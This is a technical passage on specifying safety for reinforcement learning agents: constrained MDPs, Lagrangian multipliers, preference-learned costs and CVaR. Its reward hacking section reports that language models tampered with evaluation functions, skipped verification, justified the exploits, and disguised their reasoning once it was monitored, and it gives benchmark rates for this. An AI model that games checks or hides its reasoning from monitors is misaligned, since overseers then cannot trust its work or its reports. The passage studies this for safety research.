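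The temporal axiom explains why the robot that trails one person for twenty minutes needs a memory of recent encounters in its state. Following the person for one more second may be better than a one-second detour at first but worse after nineteen minutes, and multiplying an advantage by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot turn it into a disadvantage.

The theorem also relies on Bowling and colleagues' assumption that people prefer one policy to another when, from some time onwards, they always prefer the histories the first has produced so far. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats this as one of several possible assumptions and leaves the others to future research.

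### Safety preferences that break the axioms

Suppose the building's manager allows an average of at most 0.1 hazardous seconds per trip and ranks every plan that exceeds this limit below every plan that meets it. The corridor earns about 50 per trip with no hazardous seconds. The lobby earns about 67 but averages, say, 0.15 hazardous seconds, so the manager prefers the corridor.

If a coin flip decides before each trip whether the robot goes or stays in the dock, the corridor route earns 25 on average, still with no hazardous seconds. The lobby route earns an average of 33.5 with 0.075 hazardous seconds, which is within the limit, so the manager now prefers the lobby. This reversal violates independence because the coin flip mixes the same alternative, staying in the dock, into both plans.

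The limit also violates continuity. Suppose a slower drive through the lobby earns 60 with exactly 0.1 hazardous seconds. The manager ranks this plan first, the corridor second and the fast lobby drive last. Continuity requires some mixture of the two lobby drives to be exactly as good as the corridor. But any mixture that includes the fast drive, even once in a million trips, breaks the limit and ranks below the corridor. The slower drive alone ranks above the corridor, so no mixture is exactly as good.

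Bowling and colleagues demonstrate both violations in a small abstract problem and conclude that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of a goal. The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári had earlier presented such problems as a challenge to the reward hypothesis. Which interpretation is better depends on whether the people who set limits would still accept the reversal once they saw it. The reversal looks odd in a rule meant to protect people, because idle trips lower the average exposure and so allow dangerous trips. But a regulator may have good reasons to limit average exposure, and a designer has to comply whether or not the rule satisfies the axioms.

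A different preference gives safety absolute priority, so that no saving of time justifies any added chance of a death. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study a closely related axiom called Safety First, under which a gamble with any chance of the catastrophic outcome is worse than every gamble among safe outcomes. The axiom is incompatible with continuity but compatible with independence. Building on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, they show that such a preference needs a two-part reward. The agent first compares policies by their probability of staying safe, and uses the ordinary return only to break ties. This ordering is called lexicographic, because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter.

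Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with a small map on which some moves carry a 10% chance of an unsafe outcome. From one starting point, the best policy takes a safer path, even though that means missing a high reward. From another, both directions are equally safe, so the best policy heads for the higher reward. They also prove that optimal policies under such rewards keep many convenient properties of ordinary reinforcement learning that don't hold in constrained problems.

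In a real building, however, two routes almost never have exactly the same risk, so the ordinary return would hardly ever matter and the robot would again stay in its dock. Some lexicographic methods avoid this by letting the agent give up a small, specified amount of safety, called slack, for more reward. Someone then has to choose that amount, which requires the same judgement as setting a penalty weight or a limit.

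People may also dislike unpredictable results, which a designer can reflect by subtracting a multiple of the return's variance from its mean. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between an action worth 0 and an action worth 1. Suppose the two random rewards are equally likely and the designer subtracts three times the variance. An agent that always chooses 1 has a mean return of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.75. An agent that chooses the opposite of the reward it received always gets a total of 1, so it has no variance and scores 1.

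To act this way, the agent has to know the reward it received at the start. If the state doesn't include that reward, no Markovian reward can make the better policy optimal. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to the temporal axiom and note that enlarging the state overcomes it.

Enlarging the state corrects the agent's behaviour here, but the variance penalty still violates independence, one of the five axioms. With the same penalty, a certain return of 1 is better than a certain return of 0. Mixing each evenly with a certain return of 0 reverses the order, because an even chance of 1 or 0 scores $0.5 - 3\times 0.25 = -0.25$, while the certain 0 still scores 0.

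### Why a single reward has to be a weighted sum

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider a designer who has a set of rewards, such as one for deliveries and one for keeping away from people, and a rule for trading their expected returns against each other. They ask when a single Markovian reward would rank every possible policy in the same order as the rule does, and prove that if any such reward exists, a weighted sum of the original rewards will do. Any trade-off of this kind that fits into one fixed reward can therefore be written as a penalty with a fixed weight. The result resembles a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that under certain conditions a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

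Many safety rules that people might want are not weighted sums. Skalse and Abate show that a single reward generally cannot reproduce a strict order of priority, a ranking by the worst-performing objective, or a ranking by the number of thresholds a policy meets. It also generally cannot reproduce a rule that maximises one return while keeping another above a threshold, which is the form of the manager's limit. A single reward can replace that limit only in trivial cases, where every policy meets it, no policy meets it, or the two original rewards already rank policies identically.

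Their second theorem concerns aversion to risk. Most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than an even chance of $2 million or nothing, although the gamble is worth more on average. Economists explain this with a utility that rises more slowly as the amount of money grows. Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice, a designer cannot adjust the reward so that the new return is a similarly flattened version of the old one. If a new reward ranks all conceivable sequences of states and actions in the same order as the old one, its return can differ only by a constant and a change of scale, which do not affect the agent's attitude to risk.

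The theorem covers all conceivable sequences, including many that cannot happen in a given environment. In some environments a flattened return is possible, for example where only one path leads to each state, so the history can be read from the state. Skalse and Abate give little weight to such cases because the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the same reward would produce different behaviour in other environments.

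A third group of tasks depends on what the agent could do as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks, and their main example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". The delivery robot would break this rule by going through a door that locks behind it, even if it had no reason to come back. If the designer knows the building completely, an ordinary reward can express the rule by penalising every position the robot can't return from. But no single reward can express a modal task in all environments, unless the task doesn't really depend on the environment. A penalty that is correct for one office may therefore be wrong for another. Abel and colleagues prove a related result, that one reward may fail to express a task across several environments even when each environment has a reward that would.

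These results concern the ranking of all policies, and the limits mostly disappear if the designer cares only about which policy is optimal. A designer can make any policy that is deterministic and stationary (follows the same rule at all times) optimal by giving a reward of 1 for the action it would choose in each state and 0 for every other action. But to write that reward, the designer must already know the right action in every state, which training was supposed to find. Skalse and Abate also note that training in a complex environment seldom finds the optimal policy, so the reward must rank imperfect policies correctly too. Two policies may both fall just short of the optimum, even though one delivers parcels slightly late and the other occasionally knocks somebody over.

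Abel and colleagues examined a case in between, in which the designer specifies a set of acceptable policies and a reward has to make exactly those policies optimal. For some simple tasks, no such reward exists. On a grid where the state is the agent's position, no Markovian reward can express "always move in the same direction" by making the four policies that do so better than all others. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, if the environment is finite and the designer knows it fully. They tried it on random sets of policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and nearly every condition they tested included some tasks that no Markovian reward could express.

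They also used the algorithm on a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways on each move. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, an agent following either one chose a move that could not end in the fire and relied on a slip to make progress. Over 50 runs, an agent with the constructed reward quickly learned one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the agent learned a policy that was close to these but not identical.

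### A reward that changes during training

The limits above apply to a reward that stays fixed while the agent learns. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) lets the reward change. It describes a policy by the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. The ordinary objective is the sum of these shares, weighted by the rewards. In a convex Markov decision process (MDP), the designer can instead minimise any convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the shares.

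Say an office has two lobbies, and the manager wants the robot to divide its trips equally so that the people in one lobby don't bear all the risk. If $x$ is the share of trips through the east lobby, the designer can minimise $x^2+(1-x)^2$, which is lowest at one half. No fixed reward for using each lobby ensures an equal split. If the reward is higher for the east lobby, the robot always goes east. If the rewards are the same, every division of the trips scores equally well, including one that never uses the west lobby. Zahavy and colleagues prove that this problem is general, because every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, while some convex goals have no optimal policy that is deterministic.

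Their solution is a game between two algorithms. The "policy player" learns to maximise the current reward, and the "cost player" then revises the reward based on all the policies so far. In the example, the cost player could penalise each lobby in proportion to its past use. After a round in the east lobby, the west lobby has the smaller penalty, so the next policy goes west, and the average approaches an equal split. With suitable algorithms, the gap between the average policy and the best possible one shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ rounds. The same framework can include limits on harm, using a penalty weight that changes during training.

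The guarantee applies to the average of the policies, not to each one. In the example, every policy sends all the trips through one lobby, so a developer who deployed only the last policy would lose the equal split. The method also works only for goals that depend on average shares. A robot that tosses a coin each morning to choose the day's lobby has the same average shares as one that tosses a coin before every trip, but the risk to people in each lobby varies much more from day to day. Changing the reward during training therefore overcomes some of the limits of a fixed reward, including the one on constraints, but it does not in general account for risk aversion.

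### Reward hacking

A designer can also write down the wrong reward even when a right one exists. An agent may then score well in ways nobody intended, as the factory tester did when it repeatedly triggered the robot's emergency stop. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers of large language models have run into this kind of reward hacking as they rely more on reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as writing software.

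*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts a harmless but clear case that OpenAI documented in April 2026. Several versions of ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins and gremlins remarkably often. OpenAI had trained a model with a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that it wanted to offer. That reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures than to similar answers that did not. The trained models learned to mention the creatures, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to train new models, which strengthened the habit.

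This was a failure of specification, because a different reward of the same kind, without the accidental bonus for goblins, would have ranked the answers properly. By contrast, no single fixed reward can express the manager's limit on average hazardous seconds, however carefully the numbers are chosen. A designer can correct a badly specified reward after noticing what the agent does, but a preference that the reward cannot express requires a larger state, several separate rewards or a different training method. The two failures can also occur together. Skalse and Abate observe that most methods for learning a reward from human data fit a single Markovian reward, even where people's preferences don't have that form.

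Reward hacking earns a high return, so developers can't detect it from the return alone and have to look at how the agent earned it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading language models on tasks with realistic shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that evaluate the work. In 72% of reward hacking cases, the model explicitly justified the exploit in its written reasoning, and models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

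Rates differ greatly between models. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of reward hacking over 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these results:

| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
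| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, so some developers evidently control the behaviour much better than others, at least in these scenarios. The figures are a weaker guide to how often a model cheats in ordinary use, because the rate can depend heavily on the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on the second set because it could see the entire scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder. Measured rates can also be too low. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to find cheating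 in its own evaluations and treats the results as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss some instances.

Developers can add a penalty for cheating, but training can apply it only to cheating that a person or a program detects. Rogero describes research in which developers monitored the reasoning models wrote as they worked and used the monitor's findings in the training reward. This can lead models to disguise their reasoning while they continue cheating.

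## Treating harm as a separate cost with a limit

A designer who doesn't want to weigh each harm against reward can keep harm out of the reward and record it as a separate cost with a limit. The delivery robot's manager then has to decide how many hazardous seconds per trip are acceptable, rather than how many parcels a near miss is worth.

The result is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds a cost function $c$ and a limit $d$ to an ordinary Markov decision process:

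$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d$$

The designer can include several costs, each with its own limit, such as one for hazards to people and another for damaged parcels. The formula discounts costs as it does rewards, but the manager's limit of 0.1 hazardous seconds per trip counts every second equally, so the cost needs a discount factor of 1. Limits like this one violate two of the axioms behind the reward hypothesis, so a fixed penalty cannot generally replace them.

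### How training sets the price of harm

The most widely used methods are Lagrangian methods, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. They still subtract a penalty from the reward, but the training algorithm adjusts the weight on the penalty as it goes. This weight is the multiplier, $\lambda$. If $J_r$ is a policy's expected return and $J_c$ its expected cost, the combined objective is

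$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The agent runs some episodes with its current policy, and the algorithm estimates the average return and cost.
2. The algorithm improves the policy as if the reward at each step were $r-\lambda c$.
3. The algorithm replaces $\lambda$ with $\lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)$, or with zero if that is negative. The number $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier changes.

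The multiplier therefore rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it. For example, the robot's fast drive through the lobby earns 67 with 0.15 hazardous seconds, and the corridor earns 50 with none. If $\lambda$ starts at zero, $\eta$ is 100, and each round finds the best route for the current multiplier, the robot begins in the lobby. Its cost there is 0.05 over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises by 5 per round. The corridor becomes the better route once $67-0.15\lambda$ drops below 50, at a multiplier of about 113. After 23 rounds $\lambda$ reaches 115 and the robot switches to the corridor.

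The robot's cost is now 0.1 below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls by 10, to 105, and the robot goes back to the lobby. Two rounds later $\lambda$ is at 115 again. From then on the robot spends two rounds in the lobby for each round in the corridor, and its average cost is exactly 0.1. The algorithm has found a penalty of roughly 113 units of reward per hazardous second without anyone choosing it.

But the manager wants neither of the policies in this cycle. The fast lobby drive exceeds the limit by half, and the corridor earns less reward than the limit allows. A robot that randomly chose the fast lobby drive on two trips in three, and the corridor on the rest, would earn 61.3 on average and just meet the limit. The best single route within the limit is the slower lobby drive, which earns 60 with 0.1 hazardous seconds. Training never selects it because, whatever the penalty per hazardous second,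 either the fast drive or the corridor scores higher.

Real training is less regular, but it can swing in the same way. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, attribute this to a lag. The multiplier rises only after the policy has started to break the limit, and it stays high for a while after the policy has become safe. Their method adds a correction to the multiplier whenever the cost is over the limit:

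$$\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^{2}}$$

Here $g$ is the excess cost, $\lVert\nabla g\rVert$ measures how strongly the cost responds to changes in the policy, and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The correction is weaker where the cost responds more strongly, which reduces the risk of overshooting. In three running tasks, the new method still needed an average of 2.3 to 7.5 rounds of training to get back under the limit, depending on the task and on how strongly the cost responded.

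### Szepesvári's two-state example

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári uses a problem with two states, left and right, to show why finding the right weight for harm against reward is not enough. On the left the agent can stay or move right, and on the right it can only stay. Each step has a reward and a second score, which here stands for safety and must average at least zero.

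| Step | Reward | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the left | 0 | 0 |
| Move from left to right | +1 | −1 |
| Stay on the right | +1 | +1 |

Suppose the agent puts no weight on the future, so that only the first step counts, and starts on the left 75% of the time. If it makes the harmful move with probability $q$ when it is on the left, its averages are

$$\text{reward}=0.75\,q+0.25,\qquad\text{safety score}=-0.75\,q+0.25$$

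The safety score stays at or above zero only if $q$ is at most one third. The reward rises with $q$, so the best permitted policy makes the harmful move one time in three and earns 0.5 on average. A policy that never makes the move earns 0.25, and one that always makes it breaks the limit.

With a multiplier $\lambda$ on the safety score, the harmful move is worth $1-\lambda$ in total and staying on the left is worth 0. The agent should always move if $\lambda<1$ and never move if $\lambda>1$. At the optimal multiplier, $\lambda=1$, both choices are worth 0, so all policies tie. No fixed multiplier therefore singles out the policy that moves one time in three, and an agent trained with the optimal multiplier could just as well learn to make the harmful move every time.

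Szepesvári compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy does equally well, but only random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Similarly, the best policy under a limit is the one that would still do well if the multiplier changed in response. He proposes letting the multiplier adapt much faster than the policy. In a simulation with one state and two actions, this led to the right mixture, though slowly and with some oscillation. When the multiplier was slower than the policy, the policy kept swinging between extremes. He had no full proof that a faster multiplier works in general, but he notes that almost all the papers that use two speeds make the multiplier the slower one.

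A policy that chooses at random is also hard to defend after an accident. Szepesvári mentions self-driving cars as a case where randomness would raise problems of accountability. Little randomness is needed, since with one limit there is always a best policy that randomises in at most one state. Ruling out randomness makes the problem much harder, because deciding whether any non-random policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

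### A limit as an allowance

In the two-state example, safe starts on the right lower the average harm, and the best policy uses all the room this leaves under the limit to make harmful moves on the left. If the agent started on the left only 60% of the time, the best policy would make the harmful move there two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. The left state would become twice as dangerous because the agent started there less often.

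A CMDP defines the best policy as the one that earns the most reward while keeping harm within the limit. Whenever extra harm brings extra reward, that policy causes as much harm as the limit allows. The multiplier pushes training in that direction, because it falls while the cost is below the limit, which reduces the penalty for harm. If the cost stays below the limit for long enough, the multiplier reaches zero and training no longer penalizes harm.

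Under a fixed limit, a safety improvement can then end up making the robot faster instead of safer. Suppose engineers find a new route that earns 61 with only 0.02 hazardous seconds. The best policy under the limit uses this route for about four trips in ten and sends the robot through the lobby at full speed on the rest. That earns 64.7 on average and keeps the expected hazard at the limit of 0.1 seconds, whereas using the new route for every trip would cut the hazard by four-fifths. A manager who wants people in the building to benefit from the new route has to lower the limit or ask the designer to keep a penalty for hazard in the reward as well.

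### Limits on the average, on the chance of a violation and on every step

A limit on expected cost applies to the average over many episodes, so it permits very different patterns of harm. All three of these sets of 20 missions meet an average limit of 20:

| Costs of the 20 missions | Average | Missions above 20 | Worst mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every mission costs 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Ten cost nothing and ten cost 40 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
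| 19 cost 10 and one costs 210 | 20 | 1 | 210 |

If the cost is measured in seconds of fast movement near people, the last row includes a mission with three and a half minutes of it.

A designer can instead limit the probability that an episode contains any violation:

$$\Pr\left(\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)>0\right)\le\delta$$

With $\delta$ at 0.01, at most one trip in a hundred may include a hazardous second. The manager's average limit of 0.1 already implies a weaker rule, that at most one trip in ten may include one, because each hazardous second costs 1. A limit on probability has the opposite weakness to a limit on the average, because a trip with one hazardous second counts the same as a trip with 210. Tail measures, which average the worst outcomes, distinguish the two.

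The strictest option is a limit on every step. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, write it as

$$\Pr\bigl(c(s_t,a_t)\le 0\bigr)=1\quad\text{for every }t$$

where $c$ is positive when the agent breaks the rule. This suits rules such as "never cross this line", and no number of safe steps can make up for one violation. It can also rule out most useful behaviour. Somebody may step out of a doorway right beside the robot, so the robot can obey the rule for certain only by never exceeding walking pace where people might appear. Enforcing such a rule in operation usually takes a separate safeguard, such as a shield or a barrier function.

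Designers also have to decide when a limit starts to apply. Many CMDP algorithms meet it only once training has converged, as Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier violations are harmless in a simulator but not on a real robot. The paper's algorithm keeps a set of possible models of how the robot and its surroundings behave, and looks for a policy whose expected cost stays within the limit under all of them. As the robot gathers data, the models become more alike and the policy can become less cautious.

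Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the robot tries during training has an expected cost within the limit. The proof needs a starting model whose error has a known bound, and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound. It can also require a very large number of models, though far fewer were enough in their experiments. They say that nobody can certify any policy as safe without such prior knowledge. The guarantee also covers only the costs that the designer included.

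### Results on standard benchmarks

Researchers mostly compare these methods on simulated robots. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used three common sets of tasks. In Safety Velocity, a robot runs as fast as it can, and the cost comes from exceeding a speed limit. In Safety Gymnasium, a robot travels to goals or buttons, and the cost comes from entering marked regions or touching certain moving objects. In Bullet Safety Gymnasium, it circles or gathers objects and must stay within boundaries. The cost limit was 25 per episode in all three. Goal and button episodes last 1,000 steps, so if each hazardous step costs 1, the limit allows hazards in 2.5% of steps.

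Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 methods on nine tasks with the same limit. The table gives the return, then the cost, for three of the methods on four of the tasks. PPO-Lag is a standard Lagrangian method. CPO instead keeps each change to the policy small enough to predict its effect on the cost.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lag | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (running) | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,056 / 19.6 |
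| PointGoal (navigation) | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 22.6 / 26.9 |
| CarGoal (navigation) | 27.1 / 24.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 26.7 / 27.4 |
| CarButton (navigation) | 0.70 / 23.4 | 0.52 / 25.8 | 0.85 / 33.3 |

CSPO stayed below the limit on all nine tasks, while PPO-Lag exceeded it on four, reaching a cost of 30.5 in the worst case. On five of the nine, CSPO's final cost was between 23.4 and 24.5, just under the limit.

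These figures are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This makes comparisons of returns more stable but summarises safety poorly, because the runs with the highest costs matter most. A method could meet the cost limit on this measure even if a quarter of its results were far above the limit.

The choice of settings can matter as much as the stated limit. Hazra and colleagues' method, IP3O, gives the agent a small bonus for staying under the limit, and the bonus turns smoothly into a penalty as the cost rises past the limit. They report that its policies kept to the limits in Safety Gymnasium better than those of rival methods, but still broke them frequently. They had set the bonus low, which brought higher rewards. In two running tasks, a larger bonus greatly improved compliance. Two developers who announce the same limit of 25 can therefore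 end up with robots that exceed it at different rates.

In all these tasks, the simulator signals to the agent exactly when it incurs a cost. The benchmarks therefore measure how well a method keeps to a limit on known hazards. They contain nothing like the blocked fire door, because only the hazards that the benchmark's makers wrote into the cost function count.

### Learning the cost from people's preferences

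In a real building, someone has to supply both the cost function and the limit. Hazard analysis can provide much of this, but some judgements are hard to write down, such as how abruptly a robot can turn near people without alarming them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) learn the cost from comparisons instead. An annotator picks the safer of two records of the agent's behaviour and labels each as safe or unsafe.

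A neural network then learns a cost for each step. If the learned costs of the two records add up to $\hat C_1$ and $\hat C_2$, the standard Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that the annotator picks the first as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\hat C_1-\hat C_2}}$$

The probability is 50% if the two records have equal costs, and 88% if the second record's cost is 2 higher than the first's. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices. The safe and unsafe labels set the limit at zero, because the network learns to give safe records a total cost below zero and unsafe records a total cost above it.

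A model can get every comparison and every label right and still underestimate the harm. Suppose it correctly predicts a cost of 10 for each of the 19 missions that cost 10, but predicts 40 for the one that cost 210. It ranks all 20 missions correctly and places the bad one above the limit of 20, but it estimates the average cost at 11.5 instead of 20. Training can then make the robot more dangerous before the estimated average reaches the limit. Li and colleagues argue that this problem is common because real costs often have a few extreme values. For example, a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit others soon afterwards.

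Their remedy, which they call a dead zone, pushes the learned cost of unsafe records above a positive margin instead of just above zero. They tested it on six robot tasks, including the three navigation tasks below. Each cell gives the return, then the true cost.

| Task and limit | Agent given the true cost | Preferences with dead zone | Standard preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 |
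| Push, 35 | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 |
| Button, 40 | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 |

The standard model's policies exceeded the limits by 20% to 35%, while the policies trained with the dead zone met all three. This supports the diagnosis, but somebody still has to choose the margin. In Li and colleagues' tests, a margin of 0.1 was too small and 2 made the policies too cautious. They prove that the dead zone raises the learned costs of unsafe records, but not that it raises them to the right level. Their proof that training converges also requires the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, the arrangement that failed in Szepesvári's simulation.

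The method needs fresh labels as the policy changes, because a new policy gets into situations that the first set of records didn't cover. Without fresh labels, the average cost rose to 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, both over the limit. The method also assumes that annotators make no mistakes and never contradict themselves.

### Separate cost models for language models

Developers have used the same approach to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to score well on the reward model. If one score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, annotators have to trade the two off in each comparison, for example when a useful answer contains something dangerous. In Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2024), annotators judge the two separately.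 A reward model learns from the helpfulness judgements and a cost model from the harmfulness judgements. A Lagrangian method then raises the reward while keeping the average cost within a limit.

In 2026, Li and colleagues used the Safe RLHF data to compare Safe RLHF with their own dead zone method on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, another AI model, as the judge. The win rate for helpfulness was 79.4% with Safe RLHF and 80.7% with the dead zone. For harmlessness, it was 76.5% with Safe RLHF and 82.1% with the dead zone. Li and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and the 1.3-point difference in helpfulness is too small to mean much without a measure of uncertainty.

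The average cost barely changed, from −2.97 to −3.03, although the judge found a clear difference in harmlessness. One possible reason is that an average gives little information about the worst answers. Zero separates safe answers from unsafe ones, with unsafe answers above it. Nine answers with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of +6 also average −3, which looks safe, but the nine safe answers don't help the person who receives the unsafe one.

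### Learning constraints from safe demonstrations

Annotators can only label harm that appears in the records, so someone has to produce dangerous behaviour first, at least in simulation. Other methods avoid this by learning from people who do the task safely, but many rules can explain the same safe behaviour. If a demonstrator never drives the robot through the east lobby, the lobby may be dangerous, or the demonstrator may have had no reason to go there.

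One response is to treat anything unfamiliar as possibly unsafe. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) train a classifier to estimate whether a situation resembles those in the demonstrations. In unfamiliar situations, their method, SafeQIL, replaces the task reward with a penalty and discourages reward estimates higher than the agent could get in a similar demonstrated situation. They collected 40 demonstrations for each of four Safety Gymnasium tasks from people using a keyboard, and no demonstration incurred any cost. The table again gives return and then cost.

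| Task | Human demonstrators | SafeQIL | Agent with no safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 11.4 / 0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 27.5 / 49.2 |
| PointCircle2 | 24.3 / 0 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 58.8 / 392.2 |
| CarButton1 | 14.1 / 0 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 19.5 / 299.3 |
| CarPush2 | 7.5 / 0 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 1.5 / 245.4 |

SafeQIL cut the cost by 30% to 92% compared with an agent that had no safety training. But its cost was always well above the demonstrators' cost of zero, and in three of the four tasks it also received less reward than they did. Two older methods designed to infer the rule itself did worse on PointGoal1, where some of their policies had costs of about 63, higher than the agent with no safety training.

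Zhang and colleagues learn more from the demonstrations by assuming that the demonstrators are experts who earn as much reward as the rules allow. If an expert passes up a quicker path, some rule must forbid it. Their method first learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions and simulates the results, so nobody has to drive the robot into danger. Whenever a changed version would have earned more than the original, the method treats it as a violation and raises the learned cost of the situations it passes through.

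In four simulated mazes, the method located forbidden areas considerably better than earlier methods, with an average score of 0.71 against 0.43 for the best alternative. The score is the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions divided by the total area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. The test fixed the share of the map marked as forbidden at 15% for every method, so it measures whether a method finds the right places but not whether it sets the limit at the right level. The results on five simulated robots did depend on the learned limit. There, the new method broke the hidden rule on 35% to 97% fewer steps than the main competing method, which had also learned from 200,000 steps of possibly unsafe behaviour. On one task, violations fell from 82 steps in 1,000 to 15.

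Assuming that the demonstrator is an expert can lead the method to infer rules that do not exist or miss rules that do. If a person takes the back corridor out of habit, the method may conclude that the lobby is forbidden. The method also cannot detect a harm that brings no reward. Suppose people steer the delivery robot for 40 trips and always wait for the lift a few metres away from the fire door. Waiting in front of the door would be no quicker, so none of the simulated alternatives that involve it earns more, and the method has no evidence of a rule against it. If the people steering the robot did not notice the fire door and sometimes stopped in front of it, the method would learn that stopping there is allowed. Learning from preferences has the same gap, because an annotator who watches a recording in which the door looks like any other has no reason to label the trip unsafe.

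## Measuring rare and severe losses

A policy's average loss can look acceptable even if the policy occasionally does enormous damage. Suppose a robot carries out 1,000 missions and its operator scores the harm from each as a loss. The loss is zero in 990 missions, 10 in nine and 1,000 in one, so the mean is 1.09. A second policy loses exactly 2 every time. The first policy's mean loss is only a little over half the second's, although only the first can cause a disaster.

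Developers may also miss the large loss in testing. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring on each mission, the chance that it occurs in a test of 100 missions is $1-0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%. In tests where it doesn't occur, the first policy's mean loss averages about 0.09, which makes that policy look more than 20 times better than the second.

### Variance, value at risk and CVaR

One remedy is the variance penalty described earlier. The agent maximises $\mathbb{E}[G]-\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$, where $G$ is the return and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) tests this in a small simulated grid world. Over ten runs, a $\beta$ of 0.1 cut the variance of the return from about 3,000 to about 500 with little change in the mean. A $\beta$ of 0.3 cut the variance further but also reduced the return somewhat, because the agent went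 too far out of its way to avoid a frozen region.

Variance counts returns above the mean as heavily as returns below it. Suppose one policy usually earns 60 but earns 160 on one trip in a hundred, and another usually earns 62 but loses 38 on one trip in a hundred. Both have a mean of 61 and a variance of 99, so they score the same under any variance penalty.

Value at risk (VaR) looks only at the bad end. For a chosen fraction $\varepsilon$, it is the smallest level that the loss $L$ exceeds with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$:

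$$\mathrm{VaR}_{\varepsilon}=\min\{x:\Pr(L>x)\le\varepsilon\}$$

In the 1,000-mission example, exactly 1% of missions lose anything, so the first policy's VaR at 1% is zero. It would still be zero if the large loss were a million instead of 1,000. Luo and Delage give this as their reason for not relying on VaR alone in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026).

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the whole of the worst fraction:

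$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_0^{\varepsilon}\mathrm{VaR}_p\,dp$$

The worst 1% of the first policy's missions are the nine that lose 10 and the one that loses 1,000, so its CVaR is $1{,}090/10=109$.

| Measure | Policy with a rare disaster | Policy that always loses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 1.09 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 31.6 | 0 |
| VaR at 1% | 0 | 2 |
| CVaR at 1% | 109 | 2 |
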